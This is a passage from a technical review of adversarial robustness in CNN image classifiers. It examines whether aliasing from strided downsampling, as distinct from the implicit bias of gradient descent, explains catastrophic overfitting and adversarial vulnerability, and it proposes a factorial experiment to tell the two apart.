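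Even if the sharpness of the cut-off explains the difference, aliasing may not be the cause, because the crop also removes some of the fine detail that the network could memorise.

*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) tests this alternative by applying FGSM training to versions of CIFAR-10 with progressively more high frequencies removed, rather than changing the network. Filtering the images can help at smaller perturbation limits, but at 16/255 no choice of filter prevented the collapse. The paper also confirms, with its own training recipe, that FrequencyLowCut pooling prevents the collapse at 8/255, with a robust accuracy of 45.9%. It concludes that the features responsible for the collapse do not always come from very high frequencies or aliasing.

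An ablation by Grabinski and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the aliasing explanation. They worried that the crop discards too much, so they added a second path that bypasses it. In one version, this path downsampled the original feature map with a plain stride. In another, it first removed the low frequencies, so everything it passed on was aliased. PRN-18's accuracy under PGD was 38.30% with the first version, 38.02% with the second, and 38.41% with the crop alone.

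The second version is especially telling. Split a feature map into a low and a high part, $v = v_{\text{low}} + v_{\text{high}}$, and write $S$ for subsampling. Subsampling is linear, so

$$S v = S v_{\text{low}} + S v_{\text{high}}.$$

The first term is the output of FrequencyLowCut pooling, except for the wave exactly at the cut-off, and the second is the output of the added path. If the network adds the two with equal weight, the result is the same as ordinary strided downsampling, yet the ordinary PRN-18 had 0.16% accuracy under the same attack.

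The network may have learned to scale down the second path. The saved model grew by about 4 kilobytes, enough for roughly a thousand extra weights, which could scale the path separately for each channel. The network may also have avoided collapse by chance, since the ordinary PRN-18 did not collapse in any of its three runs in the ASAP paper. If neither explanation holds, then removing aliasing or fine detail is not what prevented the collapse, because the second path restores both. Measuring the aliasing in these networks over several runs would settle which explanation is right.

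FrequencyLowCut pooling might also work by smoothing the loss. If the gradient changes less between an image and its perturbed copy, one full-sized step better approximates many small ones. If this is right, methods that smooth the loss directly should also prevent the collapse, whatever the stride.

### Cures that leave the stride alone

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this prediction in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). Their regulariser, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss for each image:

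$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is random noise within the attack limit. The penalty is zero when the gradients at the two points have the same direction. It prevents catastrophic overfitting in their experiments and brings FGSM training closer to PGD training, with no change to the downsampling. The price is a longer training time, because the network has to differentiate through a gradient. They also found that random starts and free adversarial training don't reliably prevent the collapse, and that early stopping gives suboptimal networks.

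Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed catastrophic overfitting even in networks with a single convolutional layer, where aliasing cannot build up over several strides. Catastrophic overfitting in a network with no stride would show that it does not require aliasing from downsampling.

Other remedies for the collapse change how training generates adversarial examples. *SORA* (2026) reviews several, including adding more random noise, adapting the step size to each image, and starting from earlier perturbations of the same image. The 2025 work on abnormal examples penalises them directly, and *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that this eliminates the collapse with negligible extra computation.

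Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to weight drift. These accounts may describe different stages of one process, and aliasing could be one of those stages.

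If aligning gradients, using larger noise and cropping frequencies can all prevent the same collapse, then preventing it with a crop does not establish that aliasing caused it. The crop might stabilize training in the same way as the other two methods. Measuring gradient alignment with and without FrequencyLowCut pooling would help test this.

### Anti-aliased blocks with PGD training

PGD training is far less prone to this collapse, so it shows more clearly what anti-aliasing adds to an already robust network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba combined PGD training with their filters and quantile ReLU in the first two of five blocks. They trained on ℓ∞ perturbations and left half of each batch clean. The table gives accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at the largest limit, ε = 8. The number before each arrow is for PGD training alone, and the number after it is for PGD training with the anti-aliased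 blocks.

| Dataset and network | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 75.35% → 77.62% | 29.90% → 28.90% | 33.74% → 37.07% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 83.58% → 82.95% | 42.08% → 39.50% | 22.28% → 38.29% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-11 | 43.95% → 43.92% | 9.51% → 7.92% | 20.61% → 33.62% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 55.57% → 57.01% | 18.75% → 15.48% | 26.29% → 47.10% |

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba describe the ℓ∞ results as statistically equal. Most differences are small at the smaller values of ε, and some favour the anti-aliased networks. At ε = 8, however, the anti-aliased networks are less accurate in all four cases, by 1 to 3 points. On TinyImageNet, that is about a sixth of the ordinary networks' accuracy. They suggest that the structural changes reduce the number of solutions available in training, and that ordinary networks may overfit somewhat to the ℓ∞ version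 of PGD.

The pattern matches the eight-pixel example, which suggested that removing aliasing should help mainly against ℓ2 attacks. But on CIFAR-100, where no collapse distorts the comparison, FrequencyLowCut pooling gained 4.3 points under the ℓ∞ version of AutoAttack and only 0.6 under the ℓ2 version.

Some of the ℓ2 results also look too good. For the anti-aliased ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet, accuracy falls only from 57.0% on clean images to 54.4% under the one-step ℓ2 attack at ε = 8. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba write that the ℓ2 attacks "appear completely beaten". So small a drop more often means that the attack is missing perturbations that would work than that the model is robust, since a large enough perturbation can always change the model's answer.

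The unit of the ℓ2 limits is unclear, so the strength of the ℓ2 attack is uncertain. On a TinyImageNet picture, a perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of at most 3.5. If ε = 8 were an ordinary ℓ2 norm, the ℓ2 attacker could use every perturbation available to the ℓ∞ attacker, and robust accuracy could not exceed 15.48%. The measured 47.10% would then be too high by more than 30 points. The normally trained networks show similar contradictions, so a smaller unit is more likely. The same attack still halved the accuracy of the ResNet-50 without anti-aliased blocks.

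The attack may be poorly suited to the modified network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba changed only the limit and the number of steps from their software's default settings, so the step size may not have suited the larger limits. The quantile ReLU could also make the gradients less informative, as discussed earlier. The ℓ2 gains need testing with AutoAttack and with longer attacks that use several restarts before they can count as robustness.

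### Against training methods from 2025 and 2026

One-step training has improved much since 2022 without any change to the stride. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients that concentrate in a few pixels. It replaces the sign step, which moves every pixel equally far, with a step that depends on the size of each pixel's gradient. This method reaches 49.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and takes 1.42 times as long to train as FGSM. Two other one-step methods in the same benchmark, NuAT and LIET, reach 50.10% and 49.99%.

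FrequencyLowCut pooling reached 36.69% to 38.37% robust accuracy for about 1.26 times the training time. This is 11 to 13 points below the 2025 method, but the comparison is rough because the training recipes differ. FrequencyLowCut pooling also had higher clean accuracy, almost 85% compared with about 78%, and higher clean accuracy often comes with lower robust accuracy. It reached 45.9% robust accuracy with another group's recipe, which also suggests that much of the gap comes from the training rather than the pooling.

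*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) supports this with a control experiment that applies its full recipe with the ordinary FGSM step. One of three runs collapsed, but the other two reached 49.34%, so plain FGSM with a good recipe can nearly match the new method when it avoids collapse. Adding FrequencyLowCut pooling to that recipe, over many more than three runs, would show whether the pooling makes collapse rarer and whether it makes the surviving runs more robust.

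## Is aliasing a separate cause from the implicit bias of gradient training?

FrequencyLowCut pooling may have kept FGSM training from collapsing by changing how the network trains rather than by removing aliasing. The same doubt applies to other anti-aliasing layers, because researchers add them before training. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training images equally well, and gradient descent tends towards some of them. This tendency, called the implicit bias, depends on the architecture, including the stride.

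Calling aliasing a "separate" cause could mean that aliasing and implicit bias can each occur without the other, that each makes trained networks more vulnerable, or that their effects add up, so that removing the aliasing leaves the implicit bias unchanged. The first claim is easy to show, and the third is the least likely to be true.

### A preference for few frequencies, without a stride

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, studied networks with $L$ layers and no activation functions. The first $L-1$ layers are circular convolutions with stride 1, a single channel and filters as wide as the input. The last layer is fully connected. The network's score for an input $x$ is a weighted sum $\langle\beta, x\rangle = \sum_n \beta[n]x[n]$, and the sign of the score gives the class. This network and a fully connected linear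 network can both produce any weights $\beta$, so any difference in the classifiers they learn comes from training.

Suppose that some linear classifier separates the two classes. Gradient descent on the exponential loss then keeps enlarging the weights, because larger scores always lower the loss, and only the direction of $\beta$ settles. For two layers and almost all such datasets, Gunasekar and colleagues prove that this direction is the solution of

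$$\min_\beta \|\hat\beta\|_{2/L} \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_n\langle\beta, x_n\rangle \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } n, \qquad \|\hat\beta\|_p = \Big(\sum_k |\hat\beta[k]|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is the unitary Fourier transform of $\beta$, and $y_n$ is the class of training example $x_n$, either 1 or −1. With two layers, the penalty is the sum of the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients. With more layers, the penalty favours sparse spectra even more strongly, but the problem is no longer convex, and the theorem guarantees only a first-order stationary point. In a fully connected network, the penalty is the ℓ2 norm at any depth.

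The theorem assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the weights, the gradients and the phases of $\hat\beta$ converge. It does not show when these conditions hold.

The sparsity arises because each coefficient $\hat\beta[k]$ is a product of $L$ numbers, one per convolutional layer, and gradient descent favours a small total of squared weights. With two layers, if $pq = b$, then $p^2 + q^2 \ge 2|pq| = 2|b|$. The smallest possible total of squared weights is therefore proportional to the sum of the coefficients' magnitudes.

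Suppose one class is a row of eight pixels containing a wave of frequency 1 with strength 3 and a wave of frequency 3 with strength 2, where strength is the coefficient of a wave with unit norm. The other class is the negative of this row. A fully connected linear network learns to use both waves, in the ratio 3 to 2. The two-layer convolutional network uses only frequency 1, the stronger wave. This network has no subsampling and no ReLU to create new frequencies, so aliasing cannot cause this preference.

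Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, show that the same preference protects against one kind of attack. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by at most $\sum_k|\hat\beta[k]|$ times the largest $|\hat\delta[k]|$. Every training example has a score of magnitude at least 1, so a perturbation cannot change its class if every $|\hat\delta[k]|$ is below $1/\sum_k|\hat\beta[k]|$. The two-layer network minimises this sum, so it tolerates the largest possible perturbation of this type, even without adversarial training. In general, minimising a norm protects against perturbations measured in its dual norm. The dual of the sum of magnitudes is the largest magnitude, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

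Implicit bias alone can, however, make a network more sensitive to a single Fourier direction. An attacker who may use only one frequency needs a wave of strength $1/|\beta_k|$ to bring the score to zero, where $\beta_k$ is the weight on the unit-length wave. A sparse classifier puts large weights on the few frequencies it uses, so weaker waves are enough at those frequencies. In the eight-pixel example, the convolutional network has a weight of 0.333 on frequency 1, so the wave must have a strength of 3.00. The fully connected network has a weight of 0.231 there, which raises the required strength to 4.33.

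Trained networks are more sensitive to high frequencies than to low ones, which the theorem does not imply, as Faghri and colleagues point out. When Faghri and colleagues limited attacks on a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier to one band of frequencies, high-frequency attacks succeeded with a limit of 8/255 on each coefficient, while low-frequency attacks failed until the limit was about 50/255. The data, the small kernels, the ReLUs or the strides must account for this difference.

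### Aliasing without training

Aliasing also occurs before any training. Haider and colleagues calculated how strongly a strided layer with random filters confuses alias partners. The earlier finding that this confusion nearly vanishes in wide layers holds only if the kernel length is a multiple of the stride. Most strided layers don't meet this condition because they have kernels of odd length and a stride of 2.

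For an odd kernel of length $K$ with stride 2, their formula gives an average aliasing term of $1/K$ times the average response $G_0$. The term is a third of $G_0$ for $K = 3$, a seventh for $K = 7$, and all of it for $K = 1$. Adding channels does not reduce these averages. The aliasing term arises because a kernel that moves two pixels at a time reads some pixels more often than others. A three-weight kernel reads half of the pixels twice and the other half once. In two dimensions, a 3 × 3 kernel reads some pixels four times, some twice and some only once. In a wide random layer, changing a pixel that is read four times moves the output about twice as far as changing one that is read once.

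An attacker could exploit this imbalance even in an untrained network, so large aliasing terms in a trained layer with odd kernels don't necessarily come from training.

### Do small kernels favour high frequencies?

Real networks use small kernels, a case Gunasekar and colleagues left open. Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that small kernels push the learned weights towards high frequencies because, by the Fourier uncertainty principle, a filter cannot be both short in space and confined to a narrow band of frequencies. A full-width filter can concentrate on a few low frequencies, but a short filter has to spread its energy more widely, including to high frequencies.

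The principle shows that a short filter covers a broad range of frequencies, but not that it favours high ones. For example, the blur $[1, 2, 1]/4$ is short and blocks the highest frequency completely. Their proof outline also relies on an upper bound on the size of the combined spectrum, and an upper bound cannot show that the high-frequency part grows.

In a two-layer linear network with one channel and stride 1, a kernel of width 1 is a single number $a$, so the final layer must have weights $\beta/a$ for the network to compute the linear function with weights $\beta$. The sum of the squared weights is $a^2 + \|\beta\|_2^2/a^2$, and its minimum over $a$ is $2\|\beta\|_2$. This gives the same ℓ2 preference as in a fully connected network, which favors no particular frequency. In this model, shrinking the kernel from full width to one weight therefore removes the preference for few frequencies.

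The experiments are stronger evidence than the argument. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained linear networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 with kernels from 3 × 3 up to 32 × 32, the full size of the image. Networks with smaller kernels learned weights with a larger share of their energy at high frequencies, and depth increased the difference.

They also hid a signal in the training and test images by giving each class its own fixed random pattern, confined to a ring of low, medium or high frequencies. A network that picked up the pattern could classify almost perfectly, and every architecture did so when the pattern was at low frequencies. The table gives the accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers for the other two rings. Without a hidden signal, the linear networks reached 35% to 41% accuracy.

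| Architecture | Medium-frequency signal | High-frequency signal |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Full-width convolution | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Small kernels, not shared between positions | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Small kernels, shared | 94.2% | 98.5% |

The gain came from kernels that were both small and shared across positions, since networks with small kernels but separate weights at each position gained much less. All of these networks are linear, so the effect does not depend on ReLUs.

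Sparsity seems to play little part in this sensitivity. In networks with one hidden layer, the Fourier coefficients of the learned weights had an average ℓ1 norm of 1,598 with full-width convolutions, 2,232 with full connections and 2,623 with small kernels. The ℓ2 norms were all between 500 and 550, so a higher ℓ1 norm indicates a less sparse spectrum. The full-width networks had the sparsest spectrum, which agrees with the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues, but the small-kernel networks had the least sparse. The theorem therefore does not describe networks with small kernels and does not explain their high-frequency perturbations.

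The data also matter. On MNIST, where high frequencies carry almost no useful information, the spectra of adversarial perturbations did not differ between architectures.

The link between learned weights and perturbations is also weaker than the theory suggests. In a linear network, the perturbation should closely follow the weights, but the rank correlation between their spectra was only 0.24 to 0.35 in linear networks and 0.28 to 0.50 in nonlinear ones. Ortega Caro and colleagues' explanation is that an attack needs only some of the useful directions to change a prediction.

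Despite these differences, PGD succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every architecture, from linear fully connected networks to Vision Transformers. These success rates are too close to 100% to rank the architectures by robustness. The experiment shows that kernels influence which frequencies an attack uses, but not whether they influence how large the attack has to be.

### How a stride changes the preference

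If a stride changes the implicit bias, aliasing and implicit bias are not independent causes. The derivation below is our own illustration, using the method of Gunasekar and colleagues, and is not a theorem from their paper.

Take a two-layer linear network with one channel. The first layer has a full-width filter $h$ and a stride $s$ that divides $N$, with circular padding. The second layer has $N/s$ weights $u$ and produces a single score. By the alias-set formula, with unitary transforms,

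$$\hat\beta[j] = c\;\overline{\hat h[j]}\;\hat u\!\left[j \bmod \tfrac{N}{s}\right], \qquad c = \sqrt{N/s}.$$

The filter has its own coefficient for every frequency, but all members of an alias set share one coefficient of $u$. Write $A_k$ for the alias set of $k$, and $\|\hat\beta_{A_k}\|_2$ for the ℓ2 norm of the coefficients in it. For a given $\beta$, the squared weights that belong to this set add up to

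$$\sum_{j\in A_k}|\hat h[j]|^2 + |\hat u[k]|^2 = \frac{\|\hat\beta_{A_k}\|_2^2}{c^2|\hat u[k]|^2} + |\hat u[k]|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{2}{c}\,\|\hat\beta_{A_k}\|_2.$$

The two terms are equal at the minimum, and real-valued weights can reach it. Adding up the alias sets gives the smallest total of squared weights that produces $\beta$:

$$R_s(\beta) = \frac{2}{c}\sum_{k=0}^{N/s-1}\Big(\sum_{l=0}^{s-1}\big|\hat\beta[k + l\tfrac{N}{s}]\big|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

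With $s = 1$, every alias set has one member, and the penalty is the sum of magnitudes, as in the original theorem, up to a constant that depends on the convolution's scaling. With $s = N$, the first layer produces a single number, all frequencies form one alias set, and the penalty is $2\|\beta\|_2$, as in a two-layer fully connected network. Increasing the stride from $1$ to $N$ moves the implicit bias from the first penalty to the second.

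The penalty favors using alias partners together. Suppose the classifier already has a coefficient of 1 at one frequency. Adding a coefficient of 0.2 at an unrelated frequency raises the sum by 0.2, but adding it at an alias partner raises the sum by only about 0.02, since $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 1.02$.

On the eight-pixel row, frequencies 1 and 3 are alias partners at stride 2. For each stride, the table shows the classifier with the smallest penalty and the size of the perturbation that brings its score to zero.

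| | Stride 1 | Stride 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on frequency 1 | 0.333 | 0.231 |
| Weight on frequency 3 | 0 | 0.154 |
| Wave of frequency 1 needed | 3.00 | 4.33 |
| Wave of frequency 3 needed | No size works | 6.50 |
| Smallest ℓ2 perturbation | 3.00 | 3.61 |

The stride makes the classifier sensitive to the finer wave, which it wasn't without the stride, as the aliasing hypothesis predicts. But it also makes the classifier harder to fool overall, by 20% under ℓ2, because aliasing spreads the classifier's weight over more frequencies, and this spreading improves robustness under ℓ2. In this model, the effect a stride has through training can therefore counteract the harm from an attacker exploiting aliasing.

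Combined with the duality that Faghri and colleagues use, the penalty also implies that such a network best resists attacks with a fixed ℓ2 budget within each alias set, rather than a fixed limit on each frequency.

### How far the illustration carries

The alias-set penalty describes the classifier with the smallest weights, which gradient descent may not find. Gunasekar and colleagues prove a more general theorem for networks in which multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the score by a power of that constant. The strided network meets this condition. Under similar assumptions about convergence, its weights tend to a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of their squares, but this may not correspond to a stationary point of the problem for $\beta$. For example, if all the weights of an alias set are zero, a small change in one layer leaves $\hat\beta$ at zero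 there, so the point is stationary however useful those frequencies would be. Gunasekar and colleagues resolve this problem for stride 1 with a separate proof, and the strided case would need one too.

Explicit weight decay, which adds the squared weights to the loss, comes closer to the derivation. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2020) uses it to turn the training of several small convolutional networks into convex problems with the same best solution. The method starts from the same rescaling. Doubling a filter and halving the weight that follows it doesn't change the output, so the network with the smallest penalty balances the two. For a network with one ReLU layer and average pooling, weight decay becomes a sum of ℓ2 norms over groups of weights if the network has enough filters. With max pooling, the penalty is the same but the convex problem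 has additional constraints.

The form is the same as that of the alias-set penalty, but each of their groups corresponds to a pattern of active and inactive ReLUs across the training data and is unrelated to frequency. The agreement therefore supports the method but not the specific result. However, they find a preference for sparse spectra in networks with several circular convolutions and a single ReLU layer, so the stride-1 result is not confined to purely linear networks.

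Their work also helps with the restriction to one channel. For a linear convolutional layer with many filters followed by a fully connected layer, they find that weight decay becomes a nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. In the strided network, the matrix is

$$Z[j,k] = \sum_m \overline{\hat h_m[j]}\;\hat u_m[k],$$

where $m$ runs over the channels. The classifier determines only the entries with $k = j \bmod N/s$. If the rows are sorted by alias set, these entries form blocks along the diagonal, and setting everything outside such blocks to zero never raises the nuclear norm. The remaining columns have no rows in common, so the singular values are their lengths, $\|\hat\beta_{A_k}\|_2/c$. The penalty is the same as with one channel. More channels could tell alias partners apart, but for one greyscale input and one score, the classifier with the smallest weights has no need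 of them.

Depth changes the details. If stride-1 convolutions follow the strided layer, the same calculation gives a penalty proportional to $\sum_k \|\hat\beta_{A_k}\|_2^{2/L}$, so the alias sets compete more fiercely while the members of each set still share. If one stride-1 convolution comes before the strided layer instead, the penalty for the three layers becomes

$$\sum_k \Big(\sum_{j\in A_k}|\hat\beta[j]|\Big)^{2/3}.$$

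Partners no longer get the full discount, but they remain cheaper to combine than unrelated frequencies.

Kernel width matters more because it determines how strongly aliasing constrains the network. With a full-width filter, aliasing only mildly encourages a response to the alias partner, and the network can learn not to respond to it if the data favour that. With a kernel of width 1 and a stride of 2, $\beta$ is zero at every odd pixel, which forces $\hat\beta[k+N/2] = \hat\beta[k]$, so any classifier that responds to a slow wave responds equally to its alias partner. 3 × 3 kernels lie between these two cases.

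### What pooling hides and what it slows down

Fixed pooling filters also bias learning. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2020) attribute this bias to lost information and to poor conditioning, which makes gradient descent learn some directions much more slowly than others. A small calculation on the eight-pixel row shows how these two causes differ.

If a fixed pooling layer reduces the row to four values and one trainable linear layer follows it, the classifier has four free weights instead of eight, so it cannot choose its responses to frequencies 1 and 3 separately. The pooling filter fixes their ratio. If two classes differ only in a direction that the pooling removes, they are identical after pooling, and training cannot separate them.

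Poor conditioning affects how quickly gradient descent learns the remaining features. With a squared loss and a small step size, it learns a feature at a rate proportional to the square of the gain applied before the trainable weights. A feature at frequency 3 therefore takes longer to learn than an equally strong one at frequency 1, unless the pooling passes both equally.

| Pooling | Response to frequency 3, relative to frequency 1 | Time to learn a feature at frequency 3, relative to frequency 1 |
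|---|---|---|
| Plain subsampling | 1.00 | 1 |
| Average of two pixels | 0.41 | 5.8 |
| Blur $[1, 2, 1]/4$, then subsampling | 0.17 | 34 |
| Frequency crop | 0 | Never learned |

The middle column measures aliasing and the last column measures a bias in learning. A better anti-aliasing filter reduces aliasing but increases the bias, because the filter's response curve determines both. If a network with a blur is more robust, the reason may be that less of the perturbation aliases, or that the network did not train long enough to learn fragile fine detail. Training for longer could distinguish these explanations, since it weakens the learning bias without changing the effect of the blur on aliasing.

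A trainable convolution before the pooling can compensate for all of these filters except the crop, as it can for the earlier blurs, so in a real network the other ratios are starting points that training can change.

### Separate in principle, entangled in practice

The best argument for treating aliasing as a separate cause is that it needs no assumptions about training. Tsuzuku and Sato's propositions about sinusoidal directions and alias sets hold for any weights, random or trained, and the theorems on implicit bias hold for networks that never subsample. Some interventions also change only one of the two. For example, Krishnamachari and colleagues moved a network's sensitivity from one frequency band to another by changing the training loss while keeping every stride in place.

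But that experiment shows only that the training loss can override the architecture. The stride may still have influenced the preference in the first place. The experiments on anti-aliased networks don't remove the aliasing while leaving the learned preferences alone, because retraining a network gives it new weights. Zhang's filters made the learned convolutions smoother throughout the network, which is the kind of side effect to expect from the calculations above.

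Vision Transformers at first seem to provide a clean test. Ortega Caro and colleagues kept the patch size and stride but gave each patch its own weights in the opening layer, which normally applies the same weights to every patch. Attacks on the new networks had lower frequencies at all three patch sizes, so the stride alone does not produce the high frequencies.

However, aliasing as the alias-set formula describes it also depends on shared weights. A layer with different weights for each patch scatters an input frequency over many output frequencies instead of folding it onto one. Removing the sharing therefore removed both the convolution and this form of aliasing, so the result supports the importance of shared kernels but is not evidence against aliasing. Accuracy also fell from 79.8% to 75.3% for the smallest patches and from 78.4% to 74.5% for the largest, but hardly changed for the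 middle size.

The evidence that either aliasing or implicit bias contributes to vulnerability in trained networks is weak. Removing aliasing at the strides raised a normally trained network's accuracy under strong attacks by only a few points. Changing the kernels changed the frequencies of the attacks, but the attacks still succeeded. Both aliasing and implicit bias influence which perturbations are harmful, but neither has been shown to be a main reason why harmful perturbations exist.

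### An experiment that could separate them

A factorial experiment trains a network for every combination of several factors, which makes it possible to see whether one factor changes the effect of another. Four factors would be enough here, in a small CIFAR-10 network with one layer that may or may not subsample:

1. **Stride:** 1 or 2.
2. **Filter:** none, or a perfect low-pass filter that deletes the upper half of the frequencies along each axis, placed after the convolution and before any subsampling.
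3. **Kernel width in that layer:** 4, 8 or 16. Even widths ensure that a stride of 2 reads every pixel equally often.
4. **Training:** standard, or on PGD examples.

The filter with a stride of 1 is the important control. It removes the same fine detail as it does with a stride of 2, but there is no aliasing from subsampling for it to prevent. Earlier experiments lacked this control. ReLUs also create some aliasing, so every version of the network should apply them on a finer grid.

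After a stride of 2, later kernels cover twice as much of the image, so the stride-1 versions need 5 × 5 kernels instead of 3 × 3 to match. A 3 × 3 kernel with gaps between its weights would cover the same area with fewer weights, but it would respond equally to frequencies $N/2$ apart. This would spoil the comparison by linking alias partners even without a stride. The 5 × 5 kernels add the same number of weights with and without the filter.

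Accuracy at a fixed limit is a poor outcome measure, because it tends to be near zero for every normally trained network. A better one is the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the prediction, found with several strong attacks. Let $r$ be the median of its logarithm over the test images, so that equal differences in $r$ stand for equal factors in size. The contrast of interest is

$$D = \big[r(2, \text{filter}) - r(2, \text{none})\big] - \big[r(1, \text{filter}) - r(1, \text{none})\big],$$

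where the number is the stride. The second bracket measures what the loss of detail does by itself. Subtracting it leaves the part of the filter's benefit that depends on the stride.

A positive $D$ would show that aliasing matters but not how, since the alias-set penalty means aliasing can also act through training. Inserting the filter into a trained network without retraining would help separate this effect from the direct one, because the learned weights stay the same and only the aliasing and the fine detail change. $D'$ denotes the same contrast for these networks.

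| Account | $D$, with retraining | $D'$, without retraining | Effect of wider kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks exploit aliasing directly | Positive | Positive, of similar size | Small, unless wide kernels learn to blur |
| Fine detail is fragile in itself | About zero | About zero | None predicted |
| Small kernels favour high frequencies | About zero | About zero | Sensitivity moves to lower frequencies at both strides |
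| The stride changes the implicit bias | Positive or negative | About zero | Changes the size of $D$ |

More than one of these accounts could be true, and a mixture would produce intermediate values. The third account predicts where the sensitivity lies but not how large $r$ is, so testing it requires a second measurement, the Fourier sensitivity of Krishnamachari and colleagues. The coherence between alias partners would show whether the stride links them as the formula requires.

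If adversarial training with PGD works partly by suppressing aliasing, it leaves less aliasing for the filter to remove, so $D$ should be smaller after PGD training than after standard training. If the filter and PGD training protect the network independently, $D$ should be about the same in both cases.

Ten runs of each of the design's 24 combinations would mean training 240 networks, which is feasible for small CIFAR-10 models. The number of runs should not be much lower, because $D$ combines four averages and so has twice the random error of a single average. In earlier experiments, effects of two or three points changed sign from one set of runs to the next.
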